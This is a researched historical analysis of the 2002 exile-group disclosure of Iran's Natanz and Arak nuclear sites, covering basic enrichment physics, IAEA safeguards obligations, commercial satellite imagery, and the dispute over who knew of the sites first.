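# The 2002 disclosure of Iran's Natanz enrichment site and its confirmation by commercial satellite imagery

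## Enrichment, safeguards and commercial satellites in 2002

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile opposition group, named two undeclared nuclear sites under construction in Iran, at Natanz and Arak. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of both and said the Natanz site was possibly a uranium enrichment plant. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects declared nuclear sites, visited Natanz with safeguards staff in February 2003, and Iran then declared two enrichment plants there. The case raises the question of whether analysts can discover secret sites from satellite images or only use the images to check leads from other people.

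### What the two plants make

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily in reactors and bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and a gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a legal text with an annex on sensitive equipment, describes the machine as a thin-walled cylinder, 75 to 400 millimeters across, that spins upright in a vacuum with its wall moving at around 300 meters a second or more. The spin pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 molecules toward the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Scoops draw off the two fractions separately. One pass changes the mix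 only slightly, so operators pipe machines together in cascades, sending the richer gas forward and the poorer gas back. An industrial plant needs thousands of centrifuges.

The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much of this sorting a machine or a plant performs. It depends on how much uranium passes through and on how far apart in composition the outgoing streams end up. For a feed of F kilograms that yields P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 fractions x_F, x_P and x_W:

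SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

If the waste still holds 0.3 percent uranium-235, a kilogram of 4 percent reactor fuel takes about 5.3 separative work units (SWU) to produce, and a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193. Making that kilogram of 90 percent uranium requires about 24 kilograms of 4 percent uranium, which account for 128 of the 193 SWU. A country that already has this much reactor-grade uranium has therefore done about two-thirds of the enrichment work, so the step from fuel to bomb material is shorter than the gap between 5.3 and 193 makes it look.

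An enrichment plant far too small to fuel a large power reactor can still produce enough uranium for a bomb. For example, 5,000 centrifuges that each perform 2 SWU a year would together provide 10,000 SWU. In a year they could produce about 1.9 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent, roughly a tenth of what a large power reactor consumes in that time, or about 50 kilograms enriched to 90 percent, enough for at least one bomb.

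Reactors that use heavy water can produce plutonium, another bomb material. Heavy water is water enriched in deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It serves as a moderator, slowing neutrons so that they split more uranium. Because it absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water, these reactors can run on natural uranium, without an enrichment plant. Some countries use them to generate electricity. But the neutrons also convert some of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium, which a chemical plant can later extract.

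A heavy water plant is worrying mainly because it implies a reactor that would use the heavy water. In *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, the Institute's paper on the two sites, Albright and Hinderstein (2002) noted that the power reactor under construction at Bushehr used no heavy water and that Iran's research reactors used too little to justify a plant. They looked for another reactor and could not find one. In May 2003, Iran informed the IAEA that it intended to build a heavy water reactor at Arak.

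Albright and Hinderstein called both kinds of plant inherently dual-use, because a government can build one for civil purposes and then convert it fairly quickly, or secretly build a copy elsewhere. Even a sharp image of a centrifuge plant therefore cannot show whether its owner wants to make fuel or bombs.

### The rules that bound Iran

As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran had renounced nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards, the declarations and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its 1974 safeguards agreement focused on nuclear material and had little bearing on buildings that contained none. Article 42 required Iran to supply design information on a new plant "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced", and a technical supplement called the Subsidiary Arrangements set the deadline. According to the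 IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the deadline from 1976 until 26 February 2003 was 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. Before that 180-day mark, Iran could build a plant and install machines without telling the IAEA. No deadline applied to Arak, because a heavy water plant does not count as a nuclear facility under such agreements.

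The IAEA's governing board moved to close this gap in 1992, when it asked governments to accept a new text requiring states to hand over preliminary design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility. Many governments agreed, but Iran did not accept the text until 26 February 2003, four days after the IAEA's visit ended. Had Iran accepted it when asked, it would have had to tell the IAEA about Natanz before construction began.

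The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, also covers activities that involve no nuclear material. A state that adopts it must declare where it makes centrifuge rotors, assembles centrifuges or produces heavy water. It must also submit its approved plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. For Arak, the duty to submit plans would have mattered most, because the unfinished plant was not yet producing heavy water. Inspectors can normally visit at 24 hours' notice, and under Article 5.c the IAEA may ask to take environmental samples at any location it specifies, whether or not the state has declared it. Iran had none of these obligations in 2002. It signed its protocol in December 2003 and, according to the IAEA (2023), applied it voluntarily until February 2006.

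The IAEA's conduct suggests that building Natanz in secret was not a breach of Iran's obligations, or at least not a clear one. The agency's June 2003 report found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations by not reporting uranium it imported in 1991, the later processing of that uranium, and the places where it was stored and processed. The report did not list the construction work at Natanz and Arak among these failures.

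A later legal opinion supports this view. In 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to the 180-day rule. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) held that Iran could not drop the newer text unilaterally. But it added that following the old rule was hard to call a breach of the safeguards agreement in itself, because the rule had been accepted as compliant for some 22 years before 1992. The argument for Iran is if anything stronger for 2002, because Iran had not yet made the commitment it abandoned in 2007.

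Iran may have missed the 180-day deadline for declaring the smaller of the two Natanz plants, a pilot facility. It told the IAEA that tests of single machines would begin there in June 2003. If Iran meant to use uranium in those tests, the deadline fell in December 2002, but Iran made no declaration until February 2003. It did not plan to install centrifuges at the much larger commercial plant until early 2005, so its duty to declare that plant was still about two years away when the NCRI held its press conference.

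Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, point out that in practice, inspectors who suspected a site still needed the Iranian authorities to let them in. Outsiders had to rely on informants, intelligence and overhead imagery to learn about an unfinished plant in a country under the old rule.

### What a private buyer could get in 2002

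Sharp satellite pictures had long been mostly limited to governments until two Colorado companies, Space Imaging and DigitalGlobe, put the satellites IKONOS and QuickBird into orbit. *Government, media focus on commercial satellite images* (LaFleur, 2003) gives the resolution of each. The QuickBird prices come from SpaceDaily's *DigitalGlobe Cuts Prices For Satellite Imagery* (2002). The IKONOS prices come from an undated company announcement, carried by SpaceNews and written after two years of sales.

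| | IKONOS | QuickBird |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | September 1999 | October 2001 |
| Resolution, black-and-white | 1 m | 0.61 m |
| Resolution, color | 4 m | 2.44 m |
| Archive price per sq km, black-and-white | $20 outside North America (earlier $35) | $22.50 (earlier $30) |
| Smallest archive order | 100 sq km | 25 sq km |
| Cost of smallest order | $2,000 | about $560 |

The IKONOS price did not apply in areas that Space Imaging's regional affiliates served. The American Surveyor's *Satellite Images of Iran Nuclear Facilities* (2004) credits the company's images of Natanz and Arak to affiliates for the Middle East and Eurasia, so a buyer of images of Iran may have paid a different price.

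Resolution here means roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. At one meter, roofs, roads, fences and excavations have clear outlines, while a car is a smudge a few pixels long. QuickBird recorded between two and three pixels for each square meter of ground, compared with one for IKONOS, but neither satellite could show what was under a roof.

Both companies took new images to order and sold old ones from their archives. IKONOS could return to the same spot about every three days and took around 1,000 images a day, mostly of places that no one was investigating. Its archive held more than 500,000 images at the time of the price cut. By the end of January 2003 it held over 900,000, according to TerraDaily's *Space Imaging Offers Online Shopping Cart At Last* (2003). Customers could search either company's catalog online by place and date. Old images were particularly useful to investigators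 because they could show a site at an earlier stage of construction.

Commercial satellite images were cheap for a buyer who knew where to look. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometers, and at QuickBird's list price a black-and-white picture of the whole country would have cost about $37 million, if the archive had held one. A 25-square-kilometer scene cost less than an airline ticket to Tehran, so a research group could afford one of a known site.

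Both companies operated under federal licenses from NOAA, whose rule *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2000) allowed the US government to limit the collection or distribution of images on grounds of national security, foreign policy or international obligations. According to the rule's preamble, officials would make such decisions at the highest level and keep any limit to the smallest area and shortest time necessary. A separate law barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign sellers.

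People in the trade called the licensing power "shutter control". News organizations regarded it as censorship in advance. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* recounts that the broadcasters' association promised to go to court the first time the government used it. A Space Imaging vice president told LaFleur in 2003 that the government had never applied the provision to his company in three and a half years of operation.

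When the bombing of Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to every IKONOS image of the war zone. Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* put the price at $1,912,500 a month. UPI (2001) reported in November that the agency had extended the deal until at least 5 January 2002. The purchase kept the pictures from the press and was simpler than issuing an order, which a court could have reviewed. The contract had lapsed by the time the NCRI disclosed the Natanz site. The only routine restriction on images as sharp as QuickBird's best was that DigitalGlobe waited 24 hours before releasing anything with a resolution of 82 centimeters or better. That delay made no difference for a building site that would take years to finish.

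### Discovery, location and identification

When people say that a satellite "found" a secret plant, they can mean any of three different tasks. One is discovery, which means learning that an unknown facility exists. For example, an analyst makes a discovery by searching images of empty desert without a tip and noticing a large fenced construction site that nobody has mentioned. Discovery is relative to the person who makes it, since a site can be new to the public but already known to an intelligence agency.

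To locate a site, an analyst starts with a claim, such as that the government is building a factory outside a certain town, and searches the surroundings until the roads, roofs and terrain fit the description. The Institute located the two sites this way, using what the NCRI had released, and bought DigitalGlobe's images of them.

Identifying a building means working out what it is for. The NCRI had said that Natanz contained a factory for reactor fuel. Based on the shape of the buildings and other sources, Albright and Hinderstein thought this unlikely and considered a gas centrifuge plant the most likely type of enrichment plant. An analyst who had the exact coordinates but didn't know what such plants look like would have learned only that Iran was building something large.

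Location and identification are both part of verification, which means checking a claim about a place that someone has already pointed out. Verification requires images of a few dozen square kilometers, while discovery may require searching a whole country. Having an image of a site also doesn't mean that anyone has discovered it. The American Surveyor dates one IKONOS image of Arak to 18 August 2001, almost a year before the NCRI gave the public a reason to look for it.

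## What the exile group said in August 2002

The NCRI, the political wing of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), named the two sites at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002. The MEK was an armed opposition group then based in Iraq. The NCRI seeks to overthrow Iran's government (Walker, *Iran Quietly Expanding Nuclear Program to Build Weapons Under 'Kavir Plan' Codename*). In 2002 both bodies were on the US list of foreign terrorist organizations. The State Department had listed the MEK in 1997 and added the NCRI in October 1999 as its "alter ego or alias", according to a ruling by Washington's federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2001). The department repeated this finding in 2001, according to Roberts's opinion for the same court (2004). The NCRI nevertheless kept offices in the United States until August 2003, when the US government froze its assets and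 moved to close the offices (Mail & Guardian, *US bans Iranian opposition group*, 2003).

### The claims about Natanz and Arak

Alireza Jafarzadeh, the group's US representative, credited the information to an NCRI defense committee and to the MEK's "command headquarters" inside Iran (*Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, 2002). He said the Natanz site was on the old road from Kashan to Natanz, across from the village of Deh-Zireh and about 40 kilometers southeast of Kashan. According to Jafarzadeh, Iran's atomic energy organization was building it under the cover of a desert-control project. He said two construction firms, Jahad-Towseh and Towseh-Sakhteman, had started work two years earlier and would finish the buildings in three months, after which workers would install the technical equipment.

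Jafarzadeh said a front company called Kala Electric handled the project's equipment, and he gave the street address of its Tehran office. The company's director, Dawood Agha-Jani, also ran the Natanz project. Iran's Supreme National Security Council supervised the work, and the secrecy had caused a dispute with local authorities. The deputy governor of Isfahan province had come to visit but could not get in.

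The Arak site was a heavy water project that had begun in 1996. Jafarzadeh said it was at the Qatran Workshop, three miles along the highway between Arak and Khondab, and close to the Qara-Chai river because the plant needed a lot of water. He identified its front company as the Mesbah Energy Company and named the chief executive, the site manager and the atomic energy official in charge. He also said the state planning and budget organization did not oversee the project's money.

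He also alleged that Iran would be able to test a nuclear device within several years and that it made and stored more biological weapons than any other country in its region. The posted text contains no evidence for either claim.

### What the group thought Natanz was for

In that text, Jafarzadeh called the Natanz plant only a "nuclear facility" and never said what it would do. NCRI officials probably said more aloud, because Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported the next day that they had described a nuclear fuel production plant and a research lab. In December, the NCRI wrote in *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) that Iran was building Natanz for "the production of nuclear fuel and supplying the reactors".

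"Fuel production" can include enrichment, or it can mean only fuel fabrication, which is pressing uranium into pellets and sealing them in metal rods. The Institute took the group to mean fabrication and thought that an unlikely purpose for the site. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis also concluded that the group had the purpose wrong. A more generous reading is that the group was vague. Either way, it left out the most important fact about the site, that Iran planned to enrich uranium there.

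This omission suggests that the group's sources knew about the builders, the managers and the office addresses but little about the machines. An organization that wanted to alarm Washington would surely have called Natanz an enrichment plant if it had known. By February 2003 the group was writing that Iran would enrich uranium at Natanz, but the Institute had by then publicly identified a probable centrifuge plant. Reuters' *USA* (2003) shows the Institute's satellite images on display at the NCRI's press conference that month. In May the NCRI's *Information on Newly-Detected Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2003) claimed that the group's August 2002 disclosure had also revealed the sites' "function".

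### How the claims held up

Outsiders could check several of the August claims within a year. In mid-2003 the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks weapons proliferation, described what the IAEA and Iran had confirmed. In December 2006 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)* imposed sanctions on several of the companies and people that Jafarzadeh had named. NBC News' *Exiled group* reported that inspectors found traces of weapons-grade uranium at Kalaye Electric (also spelled Kala Electric). Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran's Main Nuclear Facilities* gives the date Iran opened the Arak plant.

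| Claim in August 2002 | Verdict | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iran was building a secret nuclear site southeast of Kashan | Right | The IAEA's head visited it in February 2003 |
| Natanz was a fuel production plant (press reports only) | Vague or wrong | Iran declared two centrifuge enrichment plants |
| A desert-control project served as cover | Unresolved | The Wisconsin Project repeats this only as the group's claim |
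| Builders would finish Natanz in three months | Wrong for the main plant | The larger plant was still under construction six months later |
| Kala Electric was a front company for Natanz | Right about the link | The UN Security Council listed it as a provider for the pilot plant |
| Agha-Jani ran the Natanz project | Probably right | The UN Security Council listed him as head of the pilot plant |
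| Iran was building a heavy water plant near Arak | Right | Iran described the plant to the IAEA in May 2003 |
| The Arak plant was close to completion (press reports only) | Wrong | Iran opened it in August 2006 |
| Mesbah Energy was a front company for Arak | Probably right | The UN Security Council listed it as a provider for the Arak research reactor |
| The Supreme National Security Council supervised Natanz | Unresolved | Only the NCRI's own texts support it |

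The UN list is weaker evidence about the people than it looks. *Your IC At Work* (Lewis, 2006) quotes a news report that the CIA declined to suggest Iranians for sanctions, so the State Department had a junior officer search Google for names, and the CIA then approved a handful. Some people may therefore be on the UN list partly because the NCRI had made their names public. For example, the entry for Arak's site manager gives him the title Jafarzadeh had used, "operational manager".

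The NCRI also contradicted itself about who ran Natanz. In August 2002 it named Agha-Jani. But *Iran's Clandestine Nuclear Projects* (NCRI, 2003), published in February, appeared to say that a man called Madani had been in charge until five months earlier, followed by Agha-Jani, and that an engineer called Nobari had since taken over. When the UN restored its sanctions in 2025, the UN Security Council (2025) still listed Agha-Jani as head of the pilot plant.

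### What a satellite could have supplied

Satellite images could have supplied very little of the August speech. They can't show that a company in a Tehran office block buys equipment for a building site 200 kilometers away, or that officials have routed money around the budget office. Those details, like the managers' names, the cover story and the quarrel with the governor's office, must have come from people or documents, possibly through a leak of US intelligence, as Lewis believes. They gave investigators companies to trace and officials to question.

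Analysts could check the group's physical claims against satellite images. They could use the road, the village and the river to narrow the search to a small area, then look for construction at the reported stage. In December the group added measurements. It described two halls at Natanz of about 2.5 hectares each, some 8 meters underground and protected by 2.5 meters of concrete. At Arak it described towers 48 meters tall and 3 meters wide, each with 70 perforated trays inside. Analysts can estimate a tower's height from its shadow, but the trays inside are not visible in satellite images.

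Some of these figures were wrong or inconsistent. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, reports three large underground structures. The NCRI put the fenced land at Natanz at 100,000 hectares in December and at 11,000 hectares in February. The first figure equals a square about 32 kilometers on each side, and the second a square about 10.5 kilometers on each side.

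### The group's later record

On 20 February 2003, the day before the IAEA's head was due in Iran, the NCRI made one of its most useful disclosures after Natanz. It said that Kala Electric was testing centrifuges at a site on the Ab-Ali highway that was registered as a watch factory. The August 2002 speech had described the company only as a purchasing front. By June 2003 the IAEA was looking into allegations of undeclared enrichment at the site, and the uranium traces later gave the IAEA physical evidence.

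The group also made weaker claims at the same press conference. It said that Iran had hidden a test building among five similar warehouses at Natanz and would lock it during the inspection. *IRAN / NUCLEAR* (Baragona, 2003) reports that the group predicted Iran would keep inspectors out of a warehouse holding machinery moved from the plant. The building was probably real, since the Institute's images showed six large buildings in a fenced area that included the pilot plant. But Iran let the visitors see the pilot plant, where workers had already installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings. The group also alleged, without evidence, that Iran had bought four nuclear warheads from Kazakhstan in the early 1990s but had been unable to bring them to Iran.

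In May 2003 the NCRI said Iran had two smaller centrifuge sites west of Tehran, at Lashkar-Abad and Ramandeh. That summer the Wisconsin Project listed both as alleged but unconfirmed. In November the IAEA reported that Iran had been working on laser enrichment at Lashkar-Abad, so the group had again identified a real site but misdescribed the work done there.

The NCRI made a claim with a similar weakness in 2011, when it said that a factory called TABA had made parts for more than 100,000 centrifuges in four years. Albright and Stricker, in *New Claims on Iran Nuclear Program Questionable*, thought it plausible that the factory made centrifuge parts but considered the number beyond Iran's capability. They also noticed that the group had matched the factory's composite tubes to a centrifuge model that didn't use them.

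The NCRI had a lot to gain if governments believed it. It wanted to end the Iranian government's rule, and its February 2003 text closed with a call for the UN Security Council to act. It also wanted to get off the US terrorist list. By 2010 the MEK had challenged its listing three times before the D.C. Circuit (2010), and the NCRI twice. Exposing secret sites could win the NCRI support in Washington, and the Natanz disclosure did help its reputation there. These motives don't make its claims false, but many of its errors made Iran's program look bigger or closer to a bomb. In February 2003, for example, it wrote that Iran was seeking a nuclear arsenal by 2004 or 2005.

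### Lavizan-3

On 24 February 2015 the NCRI announced that Iran had been secretly enriching uranium since 2008 at an underground site it called Lavizan-3, in Tehran's northeastern suburbs. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the group named two advanced centrifuge models at the site. Iran was then negotiating limits on its nuclear program with the United States and other powers, and proof of a hidden plant could have ended the talks. Jafarzadeh again presented the claim, this time with satellite images from Google Maps, according to AFP's *Iran opposition unveils secret Tehran nuclear site* (2015). The Washington Times (2015) reported that Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress the next day that US officials knew about the facility but that it "has not been revealed yet as a nuclear facility".

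About a week later, a doctoral student published a point-by-point rebuttal, *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (Baxter, 2015). Baxter found no electrical substation or high-voltage line that could supply a large centrifuge plant. Winter images showed no melted patches in the snow where warm air from an underground hall would escape. He saw no tunnel entrance for trucks, and no vehicles appeared on the grounds in more than a dozen images taken over ten years. The ground above the supposed hall had not been disturbed since 2004.

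Some of these points are stronger than others. Baxter conceded that an experimental site might not need to move much material, and the NCRI had alleged research as well as enrichment. A small test hall would also use less power than a plant like Natanz. The undisturbed ground is harder to explain. Lewis points out in *Overview* that builders normally dig a pit for such a hall and then cover it, and Google Earth had seven images from the years when Iran was supposedly building this one. A tunneled hall could have left the surface intact, but it would still have needed an entrance and a place to dump the soil.

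Some of the most damaging evidence came from a photograph the NCRI had released, rather than from satellite imagery. It showed a lead-lined door that supposedly blocked radiation at the site. Analysts found the same picture on the website of an Iranian company that makes vault doors, and other photographs from the company matched the setting. An enrichment plant would not need such a door anyway, because uranium mainly emits alpha particles, which a few sheets of paper can stop.

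The company on the site, Matiran, said it made identity documents there. In *Civil Data*, Lewis describes how researchers found a foreign contractor who had uploaded GPS records of his drives to and from the building. The records showed no long stops at checkpoints, although the group had described a restricted military zone. The contractor confirmed that the site made identity documents and had regular foreign visitors. He could not rule out a locked basement, and Lewis concluded only that the site "probably does not house a secret centrifuge facility".

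## Who knew about Natanz before the press conference

The source of the details in the NCRI's August 2002 speech is still in dispute. The NCRI credits its own followers in Iran. Jeffrey Lewis believes that US intelligence was already watching the site and that someone leaked the information to the group. Another claim is that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, supplied it. How the NCRI learned of Natanz is a separate question from who knew first, since the United States could have known before the group did even if the group learned of the site on its own.

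### The NCRI's network in Iran

The NCRI's account of its source has barely changed in twenty years. In 2002, Jafarzadeh credited the MEK's headquarters inside Iran, and Gobadi (2022), in *NCRI-US conference calls for a firm policy vis-à-vis Iran on 20th anniversary*, again attributed the disclosure to the MEK's network in the country. Neither identified an informant, which is understandable given what Iran might do to such a person, but outsiders therefore have nothing to check. The Middle East Quarterly's reviewer of *The Iran Threat* (2007) took the disclosure as a sign that the MEK still had supporters in Iran, which assumes that supporters were the source.

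Better support comes from a 2004 speech by Hassan Rowhani, who led Iran's nuclear negotiations and had no obvious reason to credit a group his government despised with a success. Rowhani said that MEK members had traveled around Natanz, noticed that something was going on, and got close enough to take pictures. He said they had also obtained information from people by telephone. Paul Kerr, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, quoted the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006).

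But Rowhani also said that one or two employees of Iran's atomic energy organization had spied for other countries and photographed the site from the excavation stage onward. He added that Western governments had used satellites too. He gave no dates, so his account does not show which of these sources came first. He was probably repeating what Iranian security officials had concluded afterward, when they would have known about the NCRI's public claims.

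The group's later record is a partial test of whether it had a good network of its own, since such a network should keep producing good information. By May 2003 the NCRI had also identified two other real sites, the Kala Electric test site and Lashkar-Abad. Its results after that were weaker. Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel* reports that IAEA inspectors visited three locations at Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran that the group had named as a secret nuclear facility. They saw no work directly linked to enrichment, and their samples showed no sign of nuclear material. An IAEA official told Kerr in April 2005 that none of the group's reports after Natanz had led to a smoking gun, which seems harsh given the Kala Electric disclosure. The decline could mean that Iranian security broke up a network that had worked well until 2003, or that a foreign service stopped supplying the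 group.

### Mark Hibbs's account

The most detailed evidence that Washington knew about Natanz before the press conference is an article by Mark Hibbs in the trade newsletter NuclearFuel, dated 23 December 2002. Lewis quoted it at length on Arms Control Wonk in 2006, when no copy was online. Unnamed Western officials told Hibbs that American analysts at intelligence agencies and national laboratories had been "hardening suspicions" for about a year about a secret enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. The analysts based their suspicions partly on high-resolution reconnaissance images, supported by evidence of what Iran was buying and from whom.

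Hibbs's sources also said that about six months earlier the United States had given the IAEA a limited part of these findings, including the precise coordinates of both sites. The agency then assigned a few people in Vienna to examine the data using commercial satellite photographs.

Two other sources give similar dates. Associated Press (2002) reported in mid-December that IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei had learned six months earlier that Iran was expanding its nuclear facilities. Gerami and Goldschmidt put the American briefing nearly three months before the press conference. The right-hand column below shows the dates implied by each source.

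| Source | Event | Timing given | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbs | US suspicions harden | For about a year before 23 December 2002 | From December 2001 |
| Gerami and Goldschmidt | US briefs the IAEA | Nearly three months before 14 August 2002 | Second half of May 2002 |
| Associated Press | ElBaradei learns of expanding facilities | Six months before mid-December 2002 | Mid-June 2002 |
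| Hibbs | US gives the IAEA coordinates | About six months before 23 December 2002 | Late June 2002 |

The NCRI held its press conference 131 days, or a little over four months, before Hibbs's article appeared. If the briefing had come after the press conference, "about six months" would be wrong by more than seven weeks. A source can easily misremember by a week or two, but an error that large is less likely, especially about such recent events.

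The article still has weaknesses, because its sources were anonymous and spoke after the Institute's images had made Natanz famous. American officials might have wanted to show that an exile group had not learned of the site before they did. The officials in Vienna had a similar reason to show that the IAEA had been paying attention.

### What the IAEA knew

ElBaradei's remark does not confirm Hibbs's date, although Lewis treats it as confirmation. The Associated Press report mentions neither an American briefing nor coordinates, and a general expansion of Iran's facilities need not have meant Natanz. The IAEA web page *Expert Team Appraises Transport of Radioactive Materials in UK* summarizes a press briefing that ElBaradei gave in Vienna that month. He said recent reports about Iran had "not come as a surprise", and he cited six months of discussions with Iranian authorities but did not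 cite the United States.

The two explanations may both be true. If the IAEA received coordinates in June, it would have had reason to start questioning Iran, and it could mention those talks publicly without exposing a member state's intelligence. Iran may also have told the agency something general about its plans. It gave formal notice only in September, when, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran*, it told the IAEA that it was building new facilities for a nuclear fuel cycle.

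Goldschmidt's support for the earlier date carries some weight because he ran the IAEA's safeguards department in 2002. But he and Gerami wrote only that the United States "reportedly" briefed the agency. He may have been protecting a confidence, or the two may have been relying on press reports. They also noted that several governments had briefed the IAEA about possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s, so a new warning in 2002 would have been one of many.

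The strongest challenge to Hibbs's account comes from Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, who spoke at an event the NCRI held in Washington on 17 August 2022 to mark the anniversary of its disclosure. Lopez (2022), a commentator sympathetic to the group, wrote that the panelists remembered being stunned by the disclosure. According to her, they all acknowledged that they had understood Iran was working on a nuclear program, but the specific information about Natanz and Arak went beyond what they had known. If so, a senior IAEA official did not know the details of either site in August 2002.

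Lopez did not quote Heinonen on this point, and she attributed the recollection to a whole panel, most of whom had never worked for the IAEA. She also wrote that satellite photographs had helped provide details about the sites at the August 2002 press conference. She was probably thinking of the Institute's images, which came out in December. Gobadi described the same panel and wrote only that Heinonen had acknowledged the importance of the disclosure. If Heinonen had said plainly that the IAEA knew nothing of Natanz until the NCRI spoke, Gobadi would have had every reason to print it.

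Heinonen and Hibbs could both be right, even if Lopez reported Heinonen accurately. Hibbs wrote that only a handful of people in Vienna worked on the American data, and Heinonen may not have been one of them. The NCRI also disclosed details that he could not have learned from coordinates, such as the names of companies and managers. The two accounts conflict only if Heinonen meant that nobody at the IAEA had the location of Natanz before 14 August. In that case Hibbs's article deserves more trust, because he wrote it within months of the events and Heinonen was speaking twenty years later.

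The IAEA seems to have known where the sites were but little about what was in them. In another passage Kerr quoted from Hibbs's article, an official in Vienna said the agency had to get inside the buildings at Natanz but might find them empty, and worried about what ElBaradei could tell the world in that case. At about the same time, *Iran denies hidden nuclear plants* in The Irish Times quoted an IAEA spokesman as saying the agency was aware of the construction but would determine for itself what the facilities were.

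A State Department official later told Kerr that IAEA officials were "taken aback" by how advanced the centrifuge plant was when they visited in February 2003. Kerr thought the Americans might not have known how far Iran had got, or might not have passed on their concerns. Coordinates and images of roofs would not have settled that question.

### Tenet and the Khan network

American officials publicly claimed several times to have known about Iran's program, but these claims are less informative than they seem. On the day of the press conference, a State Department spokesman refused to comment because the allegations involved intelligence matters, according to the Arms Control Association. He could have given the same answer whether or not the government had a file on Natanz.

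In March 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the IAEA was discovering a much more robust Iranian weapons program than it had expected, thanks to information that "intelligence made available". Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported his remarks. Powell's remarks support the claim that the United States shared intelligence with the agency, but he did not say when, so the sharing could have begun after August 2002.

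George Tenet, the director of the CIA, went further in February 2004, when he said it was "flat wrong" to claim that reports from the Iranian opposition had surprised American intelligence. Kerr and Lewis both read this as a reference to Natanz and Arak, although Tenet spoke of reports from "last year", which would strictly mean the NCRI's disclosures of 2003. He was probably speaking loosely. He declined to give details, and he had a strong reason to point to a success elsewhere, because he was using the speech to defend the CIA's record on Iraq's weapons. Even if his claim was true, American intelligence could have expected Iran to build a secret enrichment plant without knowing where it was.

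In May 2005 Newsweek quoted current and former national security officials as saying that all the MEK's major revelations had already reached policymakers in classified form, "and from other sources". If the officials were right, Washington had not simply received the MEK's information early. They were anonymous, though, and gave no dates.

Two senior Americans seemed to give the exiles more credit when they described how the facilities became public. President George W. Bush told reporters in March 2005 that a dissident group had pointed the facilities out to the world. John Negroponte, who had been director of national intelligence, similarly said that Iran made its enrichment work public only after opponents inside the country revealed it. Lewis (2007) objected to Negroponte's remark in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*. The NCRI cited the remark in a press release as proof that it had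 been first. But a group can be the first to announce a site that intelligence agencies have been watching for months.

Lewis also argued that the United States had a source among Iran's suppliers. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, worked for the network through which the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology to several countries. In *The One Percent Doctrine*, a 2006 book about American counterterrorism, the journalist Ron Suskind reported that US intelligence had recruited Tinner in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Lewis called this the last piece of the puzzle, because the wish to protect such a source would explain why officials were reluctant to say how they knew about Iran's program.

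Tenet's 2004 speech supports part of this. He said that American spies had penetrated Khan's network over several years and that the network had offered its goods to Iran. But a supplier of centrifuge parts may not know where the buyer will install them. Tinner could have told the CIA that Iran was a customer, which would have been a good reason to look for a plant, though nothing in Lewis's account suggests that he told the agency to look near Natanz.

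American analysts already suspected an enrichment program for other reasons, so they had cause to search for its buildings. Lewis points out that the Clinton administration had worked persistently and successfully to cut off foreign help for Iran's uranium conversion facility at Esfahan. Such a plant makes the uranium hexafluoride that centrifuges need. The CIA had also told Congress in several reports before August 2002 that Iran was using its civilian nuclear program to justify acquiring technology suited to making bomb material.

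### A leak or the Mossad

If the United States did know first, the NCRI may have got its information from an American. Lewis believes that someone leaked the intelligence at about the time of the IAEA briefing, and that the group got the details wrong because it heard them secondhand. His evidence is circumstantial. According to Hibbs's dates, the press conference came about seven weeks after the briefing, and by then people in both Washington and Vienna knew the coordinates.

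The group's vagueness about the purpose of Natanz is hard to reconcile with a full leak of the American findings. According to Hibbs, American analysts suspected an enrichment plant, and anyone passing on their findings would surely have mentioned that suspicion. But a leaker might have given the group only a location, or the group might have misunderstood what it heard.

Some of the group's details also seem to have come from local sources. American procurement files could well have contained Kala Electric's name and address, but they are a less likely source for the story that the deputy governor of Isfahan was turned away from the site.

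The Israeli account rests on a single remark. Seymour Hersh wrote in *Our Men In Iran?*, an April 2012 New Yorker article, that ElBaradei had told him the Mossad supplied the information. ElBaradei said someone had told him this, but Hersh did not identify that person, who may have had direct knowledge or may have been repeating a rumor.

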